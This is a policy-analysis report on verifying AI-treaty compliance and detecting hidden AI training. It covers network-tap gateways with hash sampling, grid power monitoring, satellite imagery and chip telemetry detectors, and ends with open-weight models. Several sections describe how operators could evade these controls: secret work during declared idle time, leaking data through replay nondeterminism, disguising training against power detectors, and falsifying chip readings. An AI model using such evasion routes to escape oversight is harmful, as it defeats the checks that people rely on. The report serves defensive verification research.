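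Services that merely delete requests after answering them already cause a milder version of this problem. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate. The platform normally sent their requests through a service that kept no records, but the platform's developers had also used Claude through ordinary accounts, where they openly discussed their customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the developers returned within days, and the scientists went on using the service that kept no records.

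If Lu is right about compelled speech, the US government could not simply order the operator of a sealed service to build a way in. The operator could still act on what it sees from outside. If the hackers of September 2025 had used such a service, the operator might have noticed thousands of requests, several per second, and closed their accounts. But it could not have distinguished the hackers from a real security firm, and it would not have known which 30 organisations to warn.

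## Network taps at data centres to check an AI treaty

AI companies monitor their customers for misuse, but a treaty banning some kinds of AI development would need someone to monitor the companies and the governments behind them. Although no such treaty exists, researchers have worked out how inspectors might check compliance with one. The inspectors would place network taps at a limited number of large data centres, with the operators' consent, and would not monitor the public's traffic.

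### What inspectors would have to check

An operator would begin by declaring what its chips had done, for example that they spent March answering customers' questions with a particular model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four checks:

- The chips really produced the declared models and answers in the declared way.
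- The declared models, data and code obey the rules, for instance by passing a required safety test.
- The known data centres did no undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

Network taps can help to establish what happened at a known site. They cannot show whether the same operator has another site somewhere else.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what the rules themselves might be. They wrote this draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The draft sorts training runs by the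 number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The operator reports the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

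The draft would also require any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to register each cluster's location, chips and connections, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could visit, install cameras, measure network traffic and repeat some of the declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

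Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because so small a cluster would take too long to break the main rule. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic often used for AI. If 16 of them run at half that speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

10²⁴ / (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week, so someone with an unregistered cluster could carry out a run that inspectors ought to monitor, but would struggle to carry out a banned one.

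The limits are strict by today's standards. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. But better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ in about two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, the kind of rule that Matthew Barnett thought would plausibly require a police state. Scher and colleagues reply that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, and that governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Governments would watch far fewer people than under Bostrom's Panopticon, but they would still have to monitor what scientists study and publish.

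Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. MIRI suggests that the two countries start with smaller steps by tracking their own chips, notifying each other of large training runs and testing verification methods together.

### How the gateway works

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes one such method in detail, a Secure Gateway Device for data centres that run AI models for outside customers. The device should make it infeasible for an operator to do secret work on the chips and send the results out over the tapped lines.

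The builders first route every link between the AI chips and the outside world through the tap. A customer's question arrives encrypted with TLS, and the operator's own equipment decrypts it just before it reaches the tap. The tap therefore receives readable text, whereas one on a public cable would receive only encrypted data.

Next, the device cleans the traffic. Network data contains technical details that can vary without changing the message, and an operator could use them to hide information. The device overwrites these details, often with random values, and sends the data on at fixed times. If either side could choose the random values, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

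The device also computes a cryptographic hash (a 256-bit fingerprint) of each group of data packets. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, who note when each one arrives. The operator keeps the full text for as long as the treaty requires.

The operator may fear that the device is sending the inspectors more than hashes, and the inspectors that the operator is altering the hashes on the way. Cankaya and colleagues address both worries by using passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre into two identical signals and contain no processor that anyone could reprogram.

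A splitter on the inspectors' line gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The operator can compute the correct hashes from its own records and confirm that the line carries nothing else. It also controls when the hashes leave, so the device can't use their timing to signal to the inspectors. The inspectors use another splitter to check that the operator hasn't changed any hashes while controlling their timing. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied, which is a considerable advantage between rivals because no single known test can reliably rule out a hidden function in a chip.

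The inspectors do most of their checking later, when they pick some of the stored hashes at random and challenge the operator to produce the matching records. The operator looks up the questions and answers and sends them to a separate, secure facility. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors could supply and guard the computers there, while the operator controls what information leaves.

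Those computers hash the records again. If the new hash matches the old one, the operator has supplied the same text that crossed the cable. The computers then run the declared model on the same questions to see whether it gives the same answers. The inspectors only need to learn whether each record passed. If enough records pass, and the declared work accounts for nearly all the chips' time, little time remains for secret work.

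### How many records to check

Suppose that an operator has misreported a share *p* of its records and the inspectors choose *k* of them at random. Each choice misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* choices miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 0.1 percent of the records misreported and 3,200 challenges, this comes to 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96 percent. The total number of records does not appear in the formula. As long as it is much larger than the sample, 3,200 challenges work as well for a quadrillion records as for a million. The share of false records matters a great deal, however:

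| Share of records misreported | Chance that 3,200 challenges find one | Challenges needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | about 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | about 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | about 32,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.3% | about 3.2 million |

Random checks are therefore good at finding large-scale cheating but almost useless for finding one user who asks a chatbot about poisons. Inspectors for a treaty on training only need to find large-scale cheating, so they can leave nearly all the records unopened.

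Even 0.1 percent of a very large site's computing may be too much to leave undetected. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at half speed can perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is three times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A single run at the limit would use only 0.03 percent of the year's capacity. If the same share of records were false, inspectors would need about 10,000 challenges to have a 96 percent chance of catching the run. That number still seems manageable.

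Idle time is a bigger problem. An operator that reported its chips idle for 5 percent of the year would have time for about 150 secret training runs at the limit. A training run inside the building need not send anything through the gateway, so the operator would not have to falsify any records. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their device guards against the export of secret results but does not directly prevent secret work. The operator would still have trouble using the new model, because the model's answers should fail the replay test once they left the building. But to detect the training itself, inspectors would need other evidence of how busy the chips were, which could come from taps inside the cluster or from power measurements such as those in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

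The formula also applies to honest mistakes. If damaged files or small differences in calculation caused 0.1 percent of an honest operator's records to fail, 3,200 challenges would have the same 96 percent chance of turning up at least one failure. Under MIRI's draft, a confirmed violation could lead to sanctions, and an attempt to build superintelligence could lead to a military strike as a last resort. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures justify further inspection and what other evidence they would need before accusing anyone.

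### Storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They deliberately assume a wasteful setup, in which the service sends every token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, and the device computes a 32-byte hash for each one.

Over a year, the inspectors would store about 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes, and the operator would store another 1,260 petabytes of full records. The operator would need 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each, which would cost about €22.5 million at €500 per drive. The inspectors' drives would cost about €3.6 million. These figures leave out backup copies and the servers that hold the drives, but Cankaya and colleagues put the cost of storage at less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

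In practice the operator could compress the records, and one hash could cover many packets. If each hash covered 150 packets, the inspectors would need only 1.3 petabytes of storage, or about 50 drives. Larger groups take more work to check, though, because the replay facility has to reproduce everything a hash covers. With one hash a month, a single challenge would mean repeating a month of the data centre's work.

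### Checking without reading

A hash cannot be reversed, but someone can guess a short text and check whether its hash matches. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the inspectors could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and use them to read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could guess sequences of up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over many packets.

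With that precaution, the inspectors would have far less power over the public than an agency that intercepts messages. An inspector with a store of hashes cannot search it for a name or a topic, as FBI staff can with stored Section 702 messages. To examine a conversation, the inspectors must challenge the operator, who then knows which record they have chosen and can control what leaves the replay facility.

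However, the design creates privacy risks of its own. The operator has to keep every question and answer for as long as the treaty requires, including those of customers who would prefer a service that deletes them. Thieves might steal this archive, and a government could demand parts of it for purposes unrelated to the treaty. The design also fits poorly with the sealed chatbots described earlier, because their operators have no readable records to keep.

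### What still has to work

The gateway is a design that nobody has yet built. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation of the cleaning step handled 39 megabits a second, but the data centre in their storage example would send out about 320 gigabits a second, some 8,000 times as much.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because inspectors could install many devices side by side, and other researchers have built similar cleaning equipment that handles 100 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to record the exact timing of trades in a market where some traders try to hide their activity.

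The gateway is of little use if the building has any other connection to the outside. Inspectors would have to examine the site and keep watching it, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. Governments already accept such monitoring of nuclear facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place, and the United States stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But a trained model is a file, so it is easier to move than the material nuclear inspectors look for.

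The replay also has to be nearly exact. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and how the computer groups its work. If the inspectors tolerate these differences, an operator could use them to hide information. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining gap. It may be possible to close, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. The replay facility would still need either the same hardware as the operator or a very accurate simulation of it.

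### Taps among other methods

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification rather than relying on taps alone. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Give the clearest view of what a chip computes | Hackers could probably defeat those in today's chips |
| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
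| Power meters and other sensors | Can work with existing chips | Need trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblowers | Simple and almost ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents in other treaties | Some people can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | One country may be able to do it alone | Other countries find it hard to check the evidence |

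If two layers each missed one violation in five, and their misses were independent, only one violation in 25 would escape both.

The taps in this scheme mostly record a sample of the data that passes between chips inside a data centre. Such taps could reveal a secret training run while it was happening, which a gateway at the edge of the site cannot do. They would also handle far more sensitive material, including parts of the model itself. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their scheme is meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so it would not by itself enforce a limit of 16 chips.

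*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, is also cautious about the technology. It finds that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty are mostly the least mature. Of the methods for verifying an operator's claims, only physical inspection is ready to use. Ansari expects the most important missing mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, because companies must develop new chips and wait for them to replace old ones. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to impose the new designs.

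Ansari does not assess network taps as a separate mechanism. A gateway could probably be ready sooner than the chip-based methods, since it can be added to an existing data centre. But it needs a reliable way to replay an operator's work, and Ansari thinks the related methods for proving how a model was trained still require basic research.

Governments that wanted a treaty quickly would have to start with human inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Training moves far more data between chips than answering questions does, so a slow enough link would prevent large training runs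 while leaving a chatbot usable.

Some of these methods could be tried before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using them to enforce American export controls, by checking where exported chips are, who has them and how they are being used. However, a country that agrees to a treaty may cooperate more than a buyer trying to get round an export ban.

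### Sites that nobody declared

A network tap at a declared data centre cannot reveal an undeclared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden chips. Yet finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as dangerous models need less computing power.

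Many AI chips already have owners who are hard to identify. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work, but a treaty would have to account for the 4.5 million, which could fill about 280,000 clusters of 16.

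Taps at declared sites would still make cheating harder. A state that could no longer hide a training run in a registered data centre would need a secret building, unregistered chips and staff who kept quiet. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Such tracking works well for new chips but does not locate those already sold.

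How hard it is to find existing chips depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips, a number still several times the draft treaty's limit.

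## Power meters, satellites and other physical sensors

Encryption can hide what a computer is working on, but not the electricity it uses. A chip turns nearly all of its power into heat, and the fans and air conditioning that remove the heat use more. A large cluster of chips can therefore be detected from its load on the electricity grid, and often from outside the building, even if its owner has not declared it. Electricity companies have long searched for hidden loads, mainly cannabis farms and Bitcoin mines, and their results suggest how well a search for hidden AI chips might work.

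### Stolen power in British Columbia

Growing cannabis indoors requires powerful lamps, and many growers in British Columbia bypassed their electricity meters to run them. By the early 2010s they were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, the province's electricity company. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses police records to estimate that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a small cluster of AI chips.

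Even theft on that scale was hard to see in BC Hydro's totals. It equaled about 1.6 percent of the company's sales and a seventh of the electricity lost between the power plants and the customers. Most of that loss is heat from the wires.

BC Hydro found stolen power partly by energy balancing, which means measuring the power going into a feeder (the line that supplies a few neighbourhoods) and subtracting what the customers' meters record and what the wires should lose. If 2,000 kilowatts go in, the meters record 1,900 and the wires should lose 60, the other 40 are going somewhere without a meter. BC Hydro used about 9,100 measuring points, or roughly six per feeder, so a gap narrowed the search to a group of streets, and field crews then looked for the house.

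BC Hydro says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80 percent, although a critic in the provincial opposition disputed its figures. Energy balancing can explain only part of the reported drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the company did not begin balancing whole feeders until about 2015. Before that, it analysed data from customers' meters and from transformers. Parshall says AI wrote the study's appendices, which supply most of the detail on this case and the foreign ones below, so the more detailed figures deserve some caution.

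This method finds only electricity that nobody pays for. If a customer pays for all the power they use, their usage appears on both sides of the sum and cancels out. An AI developer with millions of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford the electricity, so a search for hidden chips has to look for suspicious customers as well as missing power.

### Heavy users in Sacramento

For more than a decade, police asked the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which supplies electricity to California's capital, to look for suspicious customers. Several times a year, the utility searched the records of all 650,000 customers for homes that used a lot of power or used it in certain patterns. It gave police more than 33,000 tips, according to EFF, a digital rights group whose lawyers challenged the programme in court.

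The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, about three times what an average American home uses. According to EFF, SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain such use. One analyst had used 3,500 kilowatt-hours the month before.

EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* gives the account of Alfonso Nguyen, a plaintiff who uses a wheelchair and says nobody in the household has ever grown cannabis. Sheriff's deputies came to search the house twice. On the second visit they said SMUD had told them the home used too much electricity, and one put a hand on his gun and threatened Nguyen with arrest. EFF also says that more than 85 percent of the city's fines for growing cannabis at home went to owners of Asian descent, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list before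 passing it on.

Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) bars SMUD from giving police such lists unless there is an actual investigation. The court found that SMUD had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. Police had requested the lists by zip code at regular intervals, on a form SMUD had drafted with the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. But the court rejected the claim that the programme violated the search and seizure clause of California's constitution, and it ruled for the city and its police chief on both claims. The protection therefore rests on an ordinary statute, which the legislature could amend to allow a search for AI chips.

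The US Constitution protects homes more firmly. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they point a thermal camera at a home to look for heat from grow lamps. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit applied the same reasoning to smart meters that record a home's electricity use every 15 minutes, since these readings can reveal when people sleep and which appliances they own. The court also doubted that the third-party doctrine applied, because people who need electricity do not really choose to share this data.

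The Seventh Circuit still let the city of Naperville collect the readings, because its utility wanted them for running the grid and would not give them to police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that shorter intervals between readings or easier access for police could change its conclusion. A programme that collected home readings to find illegal AI chips would be much harder to defend.

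However, a search for chips could mostly avoid homes. Parshall argues that even a small cluster would need far more power than a house normally uses, and probably a second air conditioner running all year. It would almost certainly be in a commercial or industrial building, where American law gives less protection against searches and inspectors can sometimes use administrative warrants.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

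Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialised computers around the clock, so a ban on mining is a closer precedent for a ban on AI training than the hunt for cannabis is. In June 2021 the Chinese province of Sichuan ordered that 26 mining projects identified by the state grid company be closed within days. In September the national government ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use, inspect large data centres and trace miners through their internet addresses.

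Most cryptocurrency miners connect to a "pool", a shared service that divides up the work. Officials in Jiangsu province searched internet traffic for connections to known pools and found 4,502 mining addresses. The machines used about 2.4 kilowatts per address, which is easy to miss in electricity data. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose machines someone had hijacked, so finding the computer did not necessarily identify the miner.

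Bitcoin mining continued in China. Cambridge researchers who track the industry put the country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at almost zero in August 2021 and 22.3 percent in September. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month, so most of it had probably been running undetected, and the researchers concluded that there was significant underground mining. Reuters, citing the tracking site Hashrate Index, reported in November 2025 that China's share was about 14 percent. These figures are estimates of a hidden activity, but they both indicate that a great deal of mining survived.

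Iran's campaign against cryptocurrency mining gives a rough idea of how much enforcement can miss. Its grid company said in 2025 that the authorities had seized 240,000 mining machines over three years and that about 700,000 were still running. If both numbers are right, the authorities had found about a quarter of the machines.

In the Russian region of Dagestan, engineers estimated the amount of hidden cryptocurrency mining in two villages by cutting off the internet without warning. Electricity demand fell by 3.2 megawatts, about as much as 900 mining machines use. The test didn't show which houses the machines were in, and it also disconnected residents who weren't mining.

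### Hidden chips on the American grid

Parshall asks how small an AI cluster the operators of the US grid could find. The study starts from 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, including its other parts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. In practice a busy server uses about 80 percent of its rating, which comes to roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling adds another 30 to 110 percent, and Parshall uses 60:

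16 chips × 1.02 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

An average American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so 16 chips use about as much as 20 households. That is about 19,000 kilowatt-hours a month, nearly seven times the lowest threshold in Sacramento. Inspectors looking for chips would therefore have no reason to investigate people for running large air conditioners.

Newer chips would make the search somewhat harder because they need less power for the same computing. A more recent air-cooled Nvidia server with the computing power of about 18 H100s uses around 18 kilowatts with cooling. The most efficient liquid-cooled equipment could match 16 H100s with 15 kilowatts, which is still as much as a dozen homes use.

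About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so the amount of power a building uses is not enough to identify a training cluster. How that use varies over time is a much better indicator. Most businesses use less power at night, and their average use is about half their peak, while a training cluster runs steadily day and night. Parshall found that only 6 of 796 buildings with measured data and an average use of at least 50 kilowatts had average use above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. In a computer model of the national building stock, the share was about 0.002 percent.

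Applied to all 943,000 buildings, the first result implies that inspectors would visit about 7,000 buildings flagged by mistake, and the second implies about 14. The measured buildings were not a representative sample, the model may leave out unusual businesses, and neither result covers buildings as small as a 16-chip site. But even 7,000 visits would be feasible, and about 85 percent of commercial meters already record electricity use at least hourly. Parshall reasonably concludes that a cluster on its own meter would be easy to find.

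Spotting a cluster from the feeder is less promising. On one line carrying about a megawatt, ordinary equipment switched 30 to 53 kilowatts on and off during the day, enough to hide a 26-kilowatt cluster. At night, the cluster's start would stand out. But the country has about 200,000 feeders, and one false alarm a day on each would add up to six million a month. Getting down to one a month nationwide would require a false-alarm rate millions of times lower, and nobody has enough data to test a detector at such a low rate.

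### When the chips share a meter

The cluster might instead be inside a factory or large office building and share its meter. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, because otherwise the added load would be noticeable. About 235,000 American sites are big enough to host 16 chips, and inspectors would have to visit some of them at random.

If a secret training run uses *S* sites among *N* possible hosts, and inspectors visit *k* hosts, the chance that they miss every site is about (1 − *k*/*N*)^*S*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they need

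*k* = *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*S*))

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 sites of 16 chips to finish within two years. With *N* = 235,000, the formula gives about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

| Size of the training run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year if each one finds any hidden chips | Visits a year if half of them miss the chips |
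|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | about 270 | about 530 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | about 2,650 | about 5,300 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | about 24,000 | about 48,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | about 91,000 | about 260,000 |

The first three rows are Parshall's results, and the last applies the same method to the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A large run is easier to catch because it needs more hosts, and inspectors only have to find one of them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use so few sites that inspectors would have to make at least three times as many visits as OSHA makes in a year. Random visits could therefore enforce a limit on today's largest models, but enforcing MIRI's proposed limit this way would be very expensive.

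The table also assumes inspectors know the size of the clusters they are looking for. If they don't, the yearly number rises to about 6,700 for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 40,000 for one of 10²⁵. But a run with 131 hosts involves many people who might talk, including electricians, building staff and the technicians who repair the servers.

Whether a 95 percent chance of detection would deter a cheat depends on how the gain from cheating compares with the penalty. A purely calculating cheat goes ahead if the probability of being caught is below gain / (gain + penalty). If the secret model is worth nine times the penalty, that threshold is 90 percent, and a 95 percent chance of detection should be enough. If it is worth 99 times the penalty, the threshold is 99 percent, and a 95 percent chance is too low.

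These results apply to a government looking for private developers in its own territory. Parshall assumes the government can trust the measurements and leaves power generated off the grid for later work. A state that secretly broke a treaty would control its own electricity company and could give foreign inspectors false data.

### What satellites can see

Satellites can photograph a new building, its cables and the rows of cooling equipment on the roof or beside it without the country's cooperation. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power of large data centres partly by counting the cooling equipment in satellite pictures.

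Physical sensors work well only for big sites. Parshall estimates that sites are easy to detect above about 10 megawatts, citing Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements. Ten megawatts can power and cool about 6,000 H100s. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in one place would need around 20,000 chips for two years and use 32 megawatts. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that. They are mostly refineries, steel mills, chemical plants and similar plants, which already have to report a great deal about their operations.

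But a site just below the limit could train a model of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months, and would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two and a half days. Satellites are also much less useful when the chips are in an existing building with large cooling units, and they cannot show what a data centre is doing.

### The rhythm of training

At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are and need to find out what the chips are doing. A power meter might detect a secret training run whose results stay inside the building, which a network gateway does not detect.

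During training, all the chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. Their power use rises and falls together by roughly 30 percent about once a second. When chips answer customers' questions, requests arrive and finish at different times, so total power use fluctuates irregularly.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for this beat using a meter on the building's power supply. The beat is hard to detect because its speed varies, for example when one overheated chip delays all the others. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of training runs when the beat was steady, but only 23 percent when its speed varied moderately.

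They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. The detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies in every piece. It then looks for the highest-scoring path through these measurements, taking one frequency per piece. A path gains points for strong fluctuations and loses them for each jump between frequencies, so a beat that drifts slowly still scores highly while random noise does not. If the score passes a threshold, the detector reports training.

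When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96 percent of them in a single five-minute window, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. A purpose-built instrument can do this easily, but an ordinary smart meter reports only every 15 minutes or every hour.

There are 288 five-minute windows in a day, so a 1 percent false alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every data centre doing lawful work. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by adding up the evidence from many windows until it is strong enough. In 2,000 simulated days of lawful work, the combined test raised three false alarms.

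An operator who tries to hide training is much more likely to escape detection in a single window. The most effective disguise tested hid training in 73 percent of windows. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87 percent of the runs that used this disguise, but longer monitoring would probably not catch most of the rest. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93 percent. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a model thousands of times larger.

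All the power readings were simulated. The simulation of training rests on published measurements and on patterns that data-centre engineers recognise, but Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of models answering questions themselves, without real data to compare it with. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on that second part, so it could be quite different at a real site. Some lawful work also draws power in a regular pattern, including certain ways of processing questions in bulk, and a site might have permission to train small models. An alarm would be a good reason to ask the operator for records, but not proof of a violation.

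### Sensors closer to the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their software identified whether the chip was training an AI model, using one to answer questions or doing non-AI work, with 97 percent accuracy on AI models that were new to it.

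They then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by between 28 and 69 percent. For each disguise, they tested software prepared with examples of the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule raised that range to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the original range is a better guide to how the detector would handle a new one.

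*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect AI training without extra equipment, using readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second in about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Their software recognised training with 98.2 percent accuracy. It did especially well when several chips worked together, as they do in any large training run, and caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised multi-chip training runs.

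The software did worst against disguises that Rahman and Tajdari designed after studying an earlier version of it. It caught 43 to 87 percent of cases when it had no examples of a particular disguise, and all of them once it had examples. An inspectorate could therefore improve its detector against a new disguise, but only after somebody had discovered it.

| Study | Source of the data | Result without a disguise | Detection of the hardest disguise |
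|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, meter on the building | Simulation | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes | 27% in five minutes, 87% in a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on the chip's cables | One real chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, the chip's own readings | Nine types of real chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |

The false-positive rate for the chips' own readings was about 3 percent per half-minute window, which would mean nearly 90 false alarms a day from one compliant chip. As with the building meter, inspectors would have to combine readings from many windows and chips before drawing a conclusion.

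Inspectors would also have to trust the readings. The operator controls the software that reports them and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if chips get new security features to prevent this. Inspectors could avoid this problem by using their own probe, but they would need access to the inside of the servers and a way to protect the probe from tampering. A meter on the building's power supply is easier to install and guard, but it measures every chip at once and gives a weaker signal.

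### Why misuse barely registers

Misusing a finished model takes very little electricity. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, which a 16-chip cluster uses in about a thirtieth of a second. No meter on a data centre could detect a single request, and even if one could, a request for help with fraud would look the same as a harmless one.

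A power meter would probably not reveal someone running an AI model at home. A powerful desktop computer running nonstop at 500 watts would use about 365 kilowatt-hours a month, roughly an eighth of the threshold that Sacramento's utility used to flag suspicious customers, which caught people with air conditioning. Few offenders would need to run one for more than a few hours. A threshold low enough to notice them would also flag people who play video games or charge an electric car.

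A criminal group that ran 16 chips of its own all day to write scam messages would use enough power for Parshall's method to find the building. The sensors that distinguish training from answering questions would correctly show that the chips were answering questions, but they would show the same thing for a company's customer service chatbot.

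## Open models and training over the internet: can monitoring keep pace?

An AI company can monitor misuse because the model runs on its computers, and inspectors can look for forbidden training because it takes place in large buildings full of computers. Open-weight models weaken the company's monitoring because people can run them on other computers. Distributed training, in which computers at several sites train one model and exchange updates over ordinary or long-distance links, may eventually let developers train without such buildings.

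### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that once developers publish a model, they permanently lose the ability to watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. But organisations can use the model without sending their data to anyone, and safety researchers can study how it works inside.

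Restrictions on a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, stop careful people only until an open model can do the same thing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that delay by taking the scores of the leading open models and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

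Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so measuring it on release day makes open models look closer than they usually are.

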